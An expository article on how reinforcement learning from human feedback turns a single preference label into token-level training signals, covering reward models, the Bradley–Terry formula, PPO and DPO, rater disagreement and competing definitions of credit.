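# Credit Assignment from a Single Preference Score: PPO and DPO in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

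## How human comparisons are used to train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where a good result is easier to recognise than to specify. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most readers can say which of two answers they prefer. Researchers applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and to language models from 2019, and OpenAI's ChatGPT made it famous at the end of 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now part of post-training, the training that follows a model's long first phase of learning to predict text from the web.

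In RLHF, a person usually judges the complete response that a model writes to a prompt. Training, however, changes the probabilities of individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up the response. The steps that turn the judgement into these changes determine what the model can learn from it.

### The language model as a policy

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws a special token that ends the response. The vocabulary is large: Meta's Llama 3 chooses among 128,000 tokens at each step, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. If x is the prompt and y a response of m tokens, the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional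 on everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Training software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (−0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here, the policy π is the language model being trained.

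### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that later work treats as standard. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Contractors therefore write good responses to a range of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and training raises the probability of those responses token by token. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, for use in a later stage.

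The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank them. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label its data and gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts. Lambert reports that each ranking covered four to nine responses, so each yielded 6 to 36 preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to use being busy as an excuse. The label records which response was preferred, but not why or by how much. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

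The third step turns the comparisons into a scoring function. Developers take a language model, often the fine-tuned one, and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. This is the explicit reward model, and its output is a scalar reward, one number for the quality of the whole response. Fitting it requires some assumption about how rewards relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For two responses A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), it gives the probability that a person prefers A as

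P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose that two summaries of a news report have rewards of 3.0 and 1.2. The difference is 1.8, and σ(1.8) is about 0.86, so the model predicts that people will choose the first summary 86 times in 100.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. If the labeller picks the first summary, the loss is 0.15 and the rewards barely move. If the labeller picks the second, the loss is 1.95 and training moves the rewards more, bringing them closer together. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the loss, so rewards of 103.0 and 101.2 would fit the data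 equally well. A reward is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward for the same prompt.

Zeng and colleagues trace the Bradley–Terry formula to theories of choice in psychology and economics. On one reading, a person perceives the true reward of each response plus some random error, and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the formula follows exactly. On this reading, the 14 choices in 100 that go the other way are noise in the judging. They might equally reflect labellers who want different things, which a single reward per response cannot represent. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

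### Optimising the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy to write responses that score highly. They rarely maximise the reward alone. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E denotes the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that the developers choose. The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it equals the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only if the policy and the reference model agree.

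The penalty acts like a deduction from the reward of each response. Suppose a response has a reward of 3.0, and the policy has made it 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and the deduction is β times that logarithm. If β is 0.1, the deduction is about 0.3 and a reward of 2.7 remains. If β is 1, the deduction cancels the whole reward, so there is no net reward for moving that far from the reference model.

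Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained on responses similar to the reference model's, so its scores become unreliable as the policy's responses diverge from these. The penalty also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward could end up giving the same high-scoring answer repeatedly. The first reason depends on the reward being an imperfect proxy. Many developers of reasoning models reward answers that a program can check, and they have dropped the penalty partly because such rewards are harder to exploit.

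Sampling discrete tokens is not differentiable, so the objective cannot be optimized by backpropagating gradients through the sampled text. PPO and DPO deal with this in very different ways.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, was used to train InstructGPT. It needs prompts, the reward model and the reference model, but no new human labels. InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts at this stage. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, called the value function or critic, estimates the reward for each partly written response. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that did better than this estimate and lowers the probability of those that did worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by much in one round. PPO updates the policy and the critic,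 but not the reward model or the reference model. Training therefore involves four models, typically all large.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, updates only the policy, using a fixed set of preference pairs and a reference model. It needs no explicit reward model, critic or fresh responses during training. DPO defines a response's implicit reward as β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference model's, and uses this reward in the same Bradley–Terry loss that would otherwise train a reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a larger weight when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards differ by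 0.14. This corresponds to a preference probability of only 0.53, so the pair still has nearly the same weight in the update as at the start of training. DPO is derived from the same objective that PPO optimizes, under the assumption that the policy can represent the ideal solution.

In an early test of the full pipeline, Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that their labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Training recipes have since become longer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how developers using RLHF in production keep revising the preference data and the reward models. Developers now also combine preference training with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. The published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning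 model from 2025, ends with a stage that uses both. Models trained with DPO or a variant of it include Meta's Llama 3 Instruct and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3.

### One action or many

Reinforcement-learning theory has two standard ways of describing what a policy does when it answers a prompt. The first is as a contextual bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses one action, receives a payoff, and the round ends. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees some information before choosing. For a language model, the prompt is the context, the entire response is a single action, and the reward model's score is the payoff. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁰²¹ possible actions for responses of 200 tokens.

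A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a series of choices. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and a transition rule that specifies which state follows from an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) defines the version for language models. The state is the prompt together with all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The transitions are deterministic. If the text so far is "The repair cost" and the policy picks "four", the next state is always "The repair cost four". By contrast, a robot that sends a command to its motors on a wet floor may end up in any of several positions.

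Researchers disagree about how much the token-level description adds. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that deterministic transitions and a reward given only at the end reduce the problem to a bandit problem, so an algorithm does not need to model partial responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) extends this argument to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues instead that the bandit description leaves out how a language model produces text and cannot represent a reward defined on individual tokens.

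The bandit and token-level descriptions rank complete responses identically and agree on the best policy, as long as the token rewards add up to the reward of the response. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which would break this agreement, but RLHF implementations almost never do. Unlike the bandit description, the token-level description includes intermediate states, so it can be used to ask what reward to expect from a half-written response. This can affect how quickly a policy learns, even if it doesn't change which policy is best.

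Common practice combines the two descriptions. Rafailov and colleagues observed in a 2024 paper that the reward model learns from whole responses, as in a bandit problem, while PPO fits its value function and updates the policy one token at a time, which they called "an interesting contradiction". Implementations combine the two by adding the reward model's score to the last token's reward. In a response of 120 tokens with a score of 1.2, the first 119 tokens receive only their shares of the KL penalty, and the last token receives its share plus the entire 1.2.

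RLHF began with rewards for individual steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers in robotics and games commonly assume an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps, which lets the fitting procedure distribute reward over the steps in whatever way best explains the comparisons. Reward models for language usually give the full text one score and do not distribute it. The original derivation of DPO stays consistent by treating the full response as a single action throughout, as in a bandit problem, although its implicit reward becomes a sum over tokens when the logarithm is written out.

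Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each token contributed to the reward of the whole response, and here the training data give only one number for the whole response. Suppose the lower-scoring of the two summaries above has five sentences and 120 tokens, and summarizes a news report on the repair of a bridge. It is clear, well ordered and accurate, except that it gives the cost as 40 million dollars when the report says 4 million. The labeller spots the error and chooses the other summary. That label rejects all five sentences together, and the reward of 1.2 applies to all 120 tokens, so neither identifies the "40" as the problem. PPO has to infer which tokens lowered the reward from the scores of many other responses, while a DPO update pushes down the probability of the rejected summary as a whole, including its four correct sentences.

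## What a single preference score keeps and what it discards

The labeller who rejected the bridge summary spotted a specific mistake, knew why it was a mistake and had some sense of how much it mattered, but the label records only the choice. Developers can recover only some of the missing information by pooling many labels.

### What the label leaves out

One loss is the location of the fault. The error is in a single token, "40", but the rejection applies to all 120.

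The label also omits the reason for the preference. The preferred summary gave the right cost, but it may also have been longer or friendlier in tone, and the label fits each explanation equally well. A reward model can learn the wrong one. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, found a likely case in summaries of dialogues. A good summary was supposed to be accurate and concise, yet 61% of the chosen summaries were the longer ones. PPO training on these preferences made one model's summaries 10% longer on average and another's 12% longer. The labels came from GPT-4, not from people, and they don't show whether the preference for longer summaries was a mistake. Some of it may have been sound, since a longer summary has room for more facts.

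The label also doesn't record how strongly the labeller preferred one response to the other. One labeller might prefer a summary because its opening sentence is slightly smoother, while another rejects a medical answer because it recommends ten times the safe dose. The two resulting labels count equally.

Most comparisons involve several qualities. One answer about cleaning products may be more complete, while the other is more careful about toxic fumes. A labeller who picks the careful answer has decided that the extra care outweighs the missing detail. The label doesn't show how much more detail would have changed their mind.

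The reward model receives the prompt and the responses but not who compared them. An engineer and a ten-year-old may prefer different explanations of how a bridge carries its load. Once developers pool the labels, their preferences look like contradictory judgments of the same responses.

### From single labels to a graded score

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information. It carries less if the outcome is predictable. If people choose one of the responses 86% of the time, for example, the label carries about 0.58 bits. Having people rank several responses collects labels faster, but the information in the resulting pairs overlaps. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses carry at most 18.5 bits in total, because nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders.

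A reward model is trained on thousands of such labels. No single label identifies a wrong figure as the problem, but if summaries with wrong figures lose most of their comparisons across many news reports, the reward model can learn to score them lower. It thus recovers some of the reasons that individual labels leave out. Its output is also a graded score, which can carry more than one bit when the policy later trains on it.

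These grades measure how reliably people choose one response over another, not how much they care. Suppose 99 people in 100 prefer the version of a text without a spelling mistake. The Bradley–Terry model then sets the two rewards 4.6 apart, the natural logarithm of 99/1. Suppose only 60 in 100 prefer the version without a dangerous dosage error, because the other 40 don't notice the error. The gap is then 0.41, so the spelling mistake lowers the reward about eleven times as much as the dosage error.

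If people never made inconsistent choices, even this information would be lost. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives the example of choosing between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of 11 and −10. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the win gave 9 instead of 11. In both cases, an error-free judge comparing the outcomes would rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

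Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that comparisons between gambles can reveal how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. If someone prefers A to B and C to D, and is indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C, then they prefer A to B exactly as strongly as they prefer C to D. RLHF labellers normally compare two definite responses, so their answers don't reveal how strong their preferences are.

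The comparisons also don't determine the zero point of the score for each prompt, because only differences in reward affect the fit. This doesn't change which policy is best, since a constant raises every response to a prompt by the same amount. But a constant added at every step can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues describe a grid in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If people compare only stretches of equal length, a reward of +1 per step fits their choices just as well, and an agent trained on that reward would avoid the goal forever. Responses differ in length, so replacing the response's score with token-level rewards can cause the same problem.

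### When raters disagree

Suppose three raters each rank three responses. One ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each rater's ranking is consistent. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their preferences, call this the Condorcet paradox.

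The Bradley–Terry model predicts a two-to-one split when the winner's score exceeds the loser's by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Here A would have to be 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible because it would put A 2.08 above itself. If each response's score can be set freely, the best fit makes its predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Each response wins three of its six comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts an even split for every pair. Three raters with no preference who tossed coins would, on average, have produced the same scores.

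Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the scores mean when raters differ in ways that the reward model cannot observe. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They proved that Bradley–Terry scores then rank the responses by their Borda count, which for N possible responses is

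BC(a) = (1/N) × Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

This is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. It matches the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score that can take any value for each response. Real training data don't meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem is more useful for indicating the direction of the distortion than for predicting it precisely.

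A Borda winner can lose to another response by majority vote. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it wins six of its ten comparisons. B loses to A but beats C by five votes to none, so it wins seven of ten. Bradley–Terry therefore scores B about 0.3 above A. If the developers had never sampled C, the same raters' votes would have put A 0.41 above B. The relative score of two responses can thus depend on which other responses are in the data.

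Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on the example, suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%. Its average value is +1.2. But 80% of comparisons favour the response without it, so the Bradley–Terry model scores a response with the information 1.39 lower than one without. RLHF then trains the chatbot to leave the information out.

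A better fitting procedure would not solve this in general, because the paper also proves that no algorithm can always recover average values, or even their order, from comparisons alone. The learned order is correct if the hidden influences act as independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The average is not always the better target, though. A Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students here but would also limit the influence of a small group with dangerous demands. Another known weakness of the Borda count is that voters, and likewise raters, can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

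The paper also tests its ideas on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful response, and for the other half the more harmless one. Reward models usually train on both halves together, without any indication of which question the rater answered. The paper fits reward models that output a mean and a variance for each response, and calculates how much of the variation in scores the text itself accounts for. The share is 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined.

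Pooling also affected safety. The team measured how often standard reward models gave the higher score to a response in which a chatbot had given in to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The rate was 52% after training on helpfulness labels, 4% after training on harmlessness labels and 25% after training on both. A version that outputs a distribution of scores, and penalises responses whose scores are widely spread, reduced the rate to 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the standard model trained on both sets. The labels therefore held some evidence of the missing context, although raters would supply that context directly if they scored each quality separately.

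### Whether one number could ever be enough

These losses come from how developers collect and pool comparisons. Researchers also dispute whether a single number could represent what people want, even if everyone stated it perfectly.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. They assume that a scalar reward can represent many different goals, including weighted combinations of several objectives. They add that even simple goals require many abilities in rich environments. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, for example, might have to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They conjecture that agents can acquire such abilities by trial and error, and cite AlphaZero, which mastered Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

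In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute the premise about goals, which is the part that matters for preference scores. They argue that a weighted sum can never favor some compromises. Suppose three answers have ratings for helpfulness and safety of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided answers always scores at least 5, while the balanced answer scores 4. They also say that no scalar can represent a lexicographic priority, under which safety always comes first and helpfulness only breaks ties. They add that an agent that observes only the combined number cannot readily adapt when priorities change.

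The argument about weighted sums has little force against reward models, because they don't have to add up separate ratings. A reward model could score each answer by the lower of its two ratings, and the balanced answer would then win with a score of 4, while the other two would score 0. A single number can represent even a lexicographic ranking if the set of possible responses is finite, as it is for any model with a length limit. The more serious difficulties arise with risk and with options that people cannot compare.

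Bowling and colleagues set out exactly when a scalar reward suffices. They examine the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. Silver and colleagues treat this as distinct from their own thesis about intelligence. Bowling and colleagues proved that, on their reading of the claim, it holds if and only if preferences over outcomes, including gambles, satisfy five axioms:

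- Completeness: of any two options, at least one is as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step before two outcomes multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

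The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical axioms, which guarantee a numerical value for each complete history. The last makes it possible to split that value into rewards that each depend only on the latest step.

Some reasonable goals fail these tests. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. A person may be unable to rank justice against mercy, which is different from finding them equally good. A forced choice between two responses hides this difference. Knox and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" in their 2022 experiment, but left those answers out of the data.

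A person who refuses any risk of a dangerous answer, whatever the gain in helpfulness, violates continuity. With a scalar reward, some gain is always large enough to compensate for a small enough risk. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals, such as maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit, can violate both independence and continuity.

The axiom about time matters less for language models. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be captured by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. For example, a reward that depends only on the current word can't capture an instruction to use either British or American spelling throughout, since "colour" may be right or wrong depending on what came before. But a language model's state includes all the text so far,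 so a reward can depend on whether the spelling is consistent.

A single number can represent the preferences of one judge who ranks definite responses consistently, but not those of a judge who cannot compare some responses or who refuses all trade-offs. It also cannot represent majority preferences that form a cycle, as those of the three raters do.

### What people compare

The meaning of the learned number also depends on how people make comparisons. When researchers fit rewards to behaviour that extends over several steps, they usually assume that people compare the sums of the rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people compare regret instead, meaning how far each behaviour falls short of the best available one. If V*(s) is the most reward that an agent can still collect from state s, and each action has a certain result, then

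regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step. Two steps towards its destination and two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2. The first route has a regret of 0, and the second has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. People who judge by summed reward would be indifferent between the routes, while people who judge by regret would prefer the first.

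The researchers taught people the rules and payoffs of a delivery game of this kind, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model predicted these preferences best, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Both models left much unexplained, and the setting was a simple grid with known payoffs.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, explain that if people do judge by regret, a network fitted on the assumption of summed rewards learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for the others. A reward describes what a step yields immediately, while the optimal advantage includes the later consequences, so an agent that knows it can pick the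 action with the highest value. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and it sped up learning in small grid worlds. However, errors in the approximation can make an agent end an episode too soon or keep it going too long.

Reward and regret give the same comparison between two complete responses to one prompt. Both responses start from the same state and have no value left to collect at the end, so V*(start) cancels and the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The distinction matters in a conversation of several turns, where a tutor's question about what a student has already tried may be of little use in itself but improve the rest of the lesson. If labellers judge each reply by its immediate usefulness, a policy that maximises each score separately will ask too few such questions. If they judge by regret, the score already includes the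 later benefit, so maximising it reply by reply is correct. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems optimised reply by reply, which the regret model would justify. But the evidence that people judge by regret comes from grid worlds rather than conversations.

Developers may be able to influence how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried showing people the regret or summed reward of each option in multi-step tasks, training them to judge by one of these measures, and rewording the question. Each method significantly shifted people's choices towards at least one of the intended preference models. Training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because people found it too tiring to apply there. The information, training and wording given to labellers therefore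 help determine what the score measures.

Credit assignment directly addresses only one of the losses described above, the missing location. The missing reason is partly a location problem too, since knowing that the cost was wrong makes it much easier to find the "40". Better credit assignment cannot restore strength of feeling, the balance between qualities or the identity of the judge, which determine whose values the score reflects and how much each person's view counts. Even if training traced every point of reward to the right token, the college chatbot would still learn to leave out the Pell Grant.

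## What it means for a token to deserve credit

Training would need a definition of credit to trace the bridge summary's low score to the "40", and researchers have several. In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked how much of a success belongs to each decision in the long series that led to it. Later authors mostly describe the problem as he did but define credit mathematically in different ways. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) compares nine measures of an action's influence on an outcome and doesn't single out any as correct. In the survey's general form, credit is a function of an action, a goal and a context. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of context, which can be just the text so far or can also include the policy that would write the rest, or the finished response.

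### A response with two choices

The measures disagree even about a response of two tokens. The first token is A or B, and the second is C or D. AC earns a reward of 1, while AD, BC and BD earn 0. The policy chooses evenly each time, so the expected reward is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after A and 0 after B. If the policy writes AC, the credit of each token is as follows:

| Notion of credit | A | C | Sum | Question |
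|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reward on the last token | 0 | 1 | 1 | When does the score arrive? |
| Same baseline-adjusted credit for every token | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 | Did the whole response beat the policy's average? |
| Advantage | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | How much better is the token than the policy's average choice at that point? |
| Counterfactual, policy rewrites the rest | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | How much better is the token than its alternative, if the policy continues from there? |
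| Counterfactual, rest stays the same | 1 | 1 | 2 | How much would this response lose if only this token were different? |
| Shapley value | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 | What is the token's share of the gain if the order of the choices doesn't count? |

The usual practice is to put the whole score on the last token, C, but this only determines when the reward arrives. Training can still reinforce A, an earlier token with no reward of its own, because a token's credit normally includes the rewards that come later.

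Giving every token the same credit requires only the score and a baseline. Here the baseline is the expected reward of 1/4, so both tokens of AC get 3/4 and both tokens of AD get −1/4. A gets 3/4 in half of the responses that begin with it and −1/4 in the other half. The average is 1/4, which equals A's advantage, but the credit from any one response is off by 1/2. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls equal credit a crude approximation but says it works for shorter responses. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) objects to it for reasoning models, whose responses can run to thousands of tokens. A decisive step then gets the same credit as a phrase that the preceding text had largely determined.

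The advantage compares a token with what the policy would have written on average at that point:

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected reward given the text s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward once the policy has added token a. Token A raises the expected reward from 1/4 to 1/2, and C raises it from 1/2 to 1. These changes always add up to the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, which is 3/4 here. PPO estimates the changes with its critic.

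Because V depends on the policy, the advantage does too. If the policy learns to follow A with C nine times in ten, the expected reward is 0.45 at the start and 0.9 after A. A's advantage is then 0.45 and C's is only 0.1, although the response and its reward are the same as before.

Counterfactual credit is the difference between the reward with a token and the reward with something else in its place. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) traces the idea in reinforcement learning to COMA, a method that isolates one agent's contribution by averaging over the other actions it could have taken. For language models, *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) takes the expected reward after the actual token and subtracts the expected reward after an alternative token drawn from the policy. The difference is 1/2 for A and 1 for C. If the policy assigns the token probability p, the token's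 advantage is this difference multiplied by 1 − p, because the average in V includes the token itself.

Researchers usually estimate such differences by sampling many continuations from a point in the response. *The Cancellation Hypothesis* uses 256 continuations with the token in place and 256 from just before it. According to *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026), feeding the earlier text back into a model does not exactly restore its earlier state, because rounding depends on how the software batches and splits the computation. Zhang advises repeating supposedly identical branches to find out how much of a small credit could be noise.

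A simpler counterfactual replaces one token and keeps the rest of the response. Replacing A with B in AC gives BC, and replacing C with D gives AD. AC earns 1 and the other two earn 0, so A and C each get a credit of 1. The credits add up to twice the reward because replacing either token loses all of it.

The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Let v(S) be the expected reward when the tokens in the set S are fixed and the policy chooses the others. In the example, v is 1/4 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with only A or only C fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Whichever of the two tokens is fixed first adds 1/4, and the other then adds 1/2. A token's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all orders, which is 3/8 for both A and C. A response of m tokens has m! orders, so practical methods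 have to sample the orders or group the tokens.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) argues for a version of this measure because the advantage can miss what a choice makes possible. In the paper's example, an agent first picks one of two branches. Its last action decides whether it earns 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin toss decides on the luck branch. Both branches are worth 1/2 to an agent that acts at random, so the advantage of the first choice is 0 either way. If the agent picks the skill branch and succeeds, the Shapley value of that pick is 1/8, because a good last action earns the 1 more reliably there. The advantage does miss this potential, but it is right about the agent's current prospects, because an agent that keeps acting at random gains nothing from the skill branch.

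### Why the labels cannot settle the question

Labels for whole responses do not show which of these numbers is right. In the token-level Bradley–Terry model that Rafailov and colleagues use, the probability of a preference depends only on the sum of the token rewards in each response. Rewards of (0, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (100, −99) for A and C therefore fit the labels equally well, provided that D's reward after A is adjusted so that AD still adds up to 0.

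Many of these divisions also lead to the same best policy. This follows from a theorem on potential-based shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, with Φ = 0 for a complete response. Shaping replaces every token reward r(s, a) with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the text after token a. (With discounting, the discount factor would multiply Φ(s′).) The theorem states that the best policies under r′ are exactly the best policies under r, whatever Φ is. Ng, Harada and Russell also gave conditions under which no other additive change is safe for every possible transition rule, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens that part of their result.

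Over a whole response, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only −Φ(prompt) remains. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every response to the same prompt by the same amount, without changing their order. The KL penalty depends on the policy's probabilities, not on how the reward is divided among tokens, so the argument also holds with the penalty.

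In the two-choice example, let Φ be the expected reward until the response is complete, and 0 after that. Φ is then 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after A and 0 after B. Shaping turns the rewards (0, 1) for AC into 0 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 and 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2, which are the advantages. The total reward for each of the four responses falls by 1/4, so AC is still the best response.

The theorem applies more broadly to language because every prefix is a distinct state that the policy can reach in only one way, by writing exactly those tokens. For any new division of the score that depends only on the text so far and keeps the total of each response, we can define Φ as the running total of the new token rewards minus the running total of the old ones. At each token, Φ then changes by the new reward minus the old one. Φ is 0 at the prompt, before any rewards are added, and 0 at the end, where the totals agree.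 Every such division is therefore a case of potential-based shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged. In a maze, by contrast, a robot may reach one square by two routes with different running totals, and no single value of Φ would fit both.

This guarantee covers absurd ways of dividing the score among tokens as well as sensible ones. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) invokes it for a method that rewards each token with the change it makes to the reward model's score for the unfinished response. The best policy would stay the same even if the intermediate scores were random numbers, as long as each prefix always got the same number.

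The guarantee does not cover a constant bonus per token, because the bonus changes the totals. Shapley values also need care, since they depend on later text. A gets 3/8 in AC but only 1/8 in AD. AC's total is still exactly 1 higher than AD's, but training often credits a token only with the rewards from that point onwards. C would then look better than D by only 3/4, because the other 1/4 of the difference is in A's reward.

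More comparisons of complete responses would not remove the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that, if choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, even unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the rewards of possible steps only up to potential-based shaping. Under the same assumption, comparisons of arbitrary fragments, including single steps, would determine the reward of every possible step, but RLHF labellers normally judge only complete responses.

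If training could compute exact advantages, the division would not affect learning either. Shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. In practice, a learner has to estimate these quantities, and the division can make that easier or harder. Wiewiora (2011) proved for several algorithms that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with Φ added to its Q-values. A good potential therefore acts like better initial estimates. The division (100, −99) is like starting with an estimate that A leads to a reward of 100, which the learner would then have to correct.

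Li, Lee and Bareinboim tested how Shapley credit affects learning in a 100-step version of their skill-and-luck task. Without noise in the rewards, several older methods matched or beat PPO with Shapley credit. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3, PPO with Shapley credit succeeded more often than any other method, and ordinary PPO failed. This shows that the choice of credit can determine whether an agent learns at all. However, they expect only a marginal gain in deterministic environments, and adding a token to a text is deterministic, so the result is weak evidence that Shapley values would help a language model.

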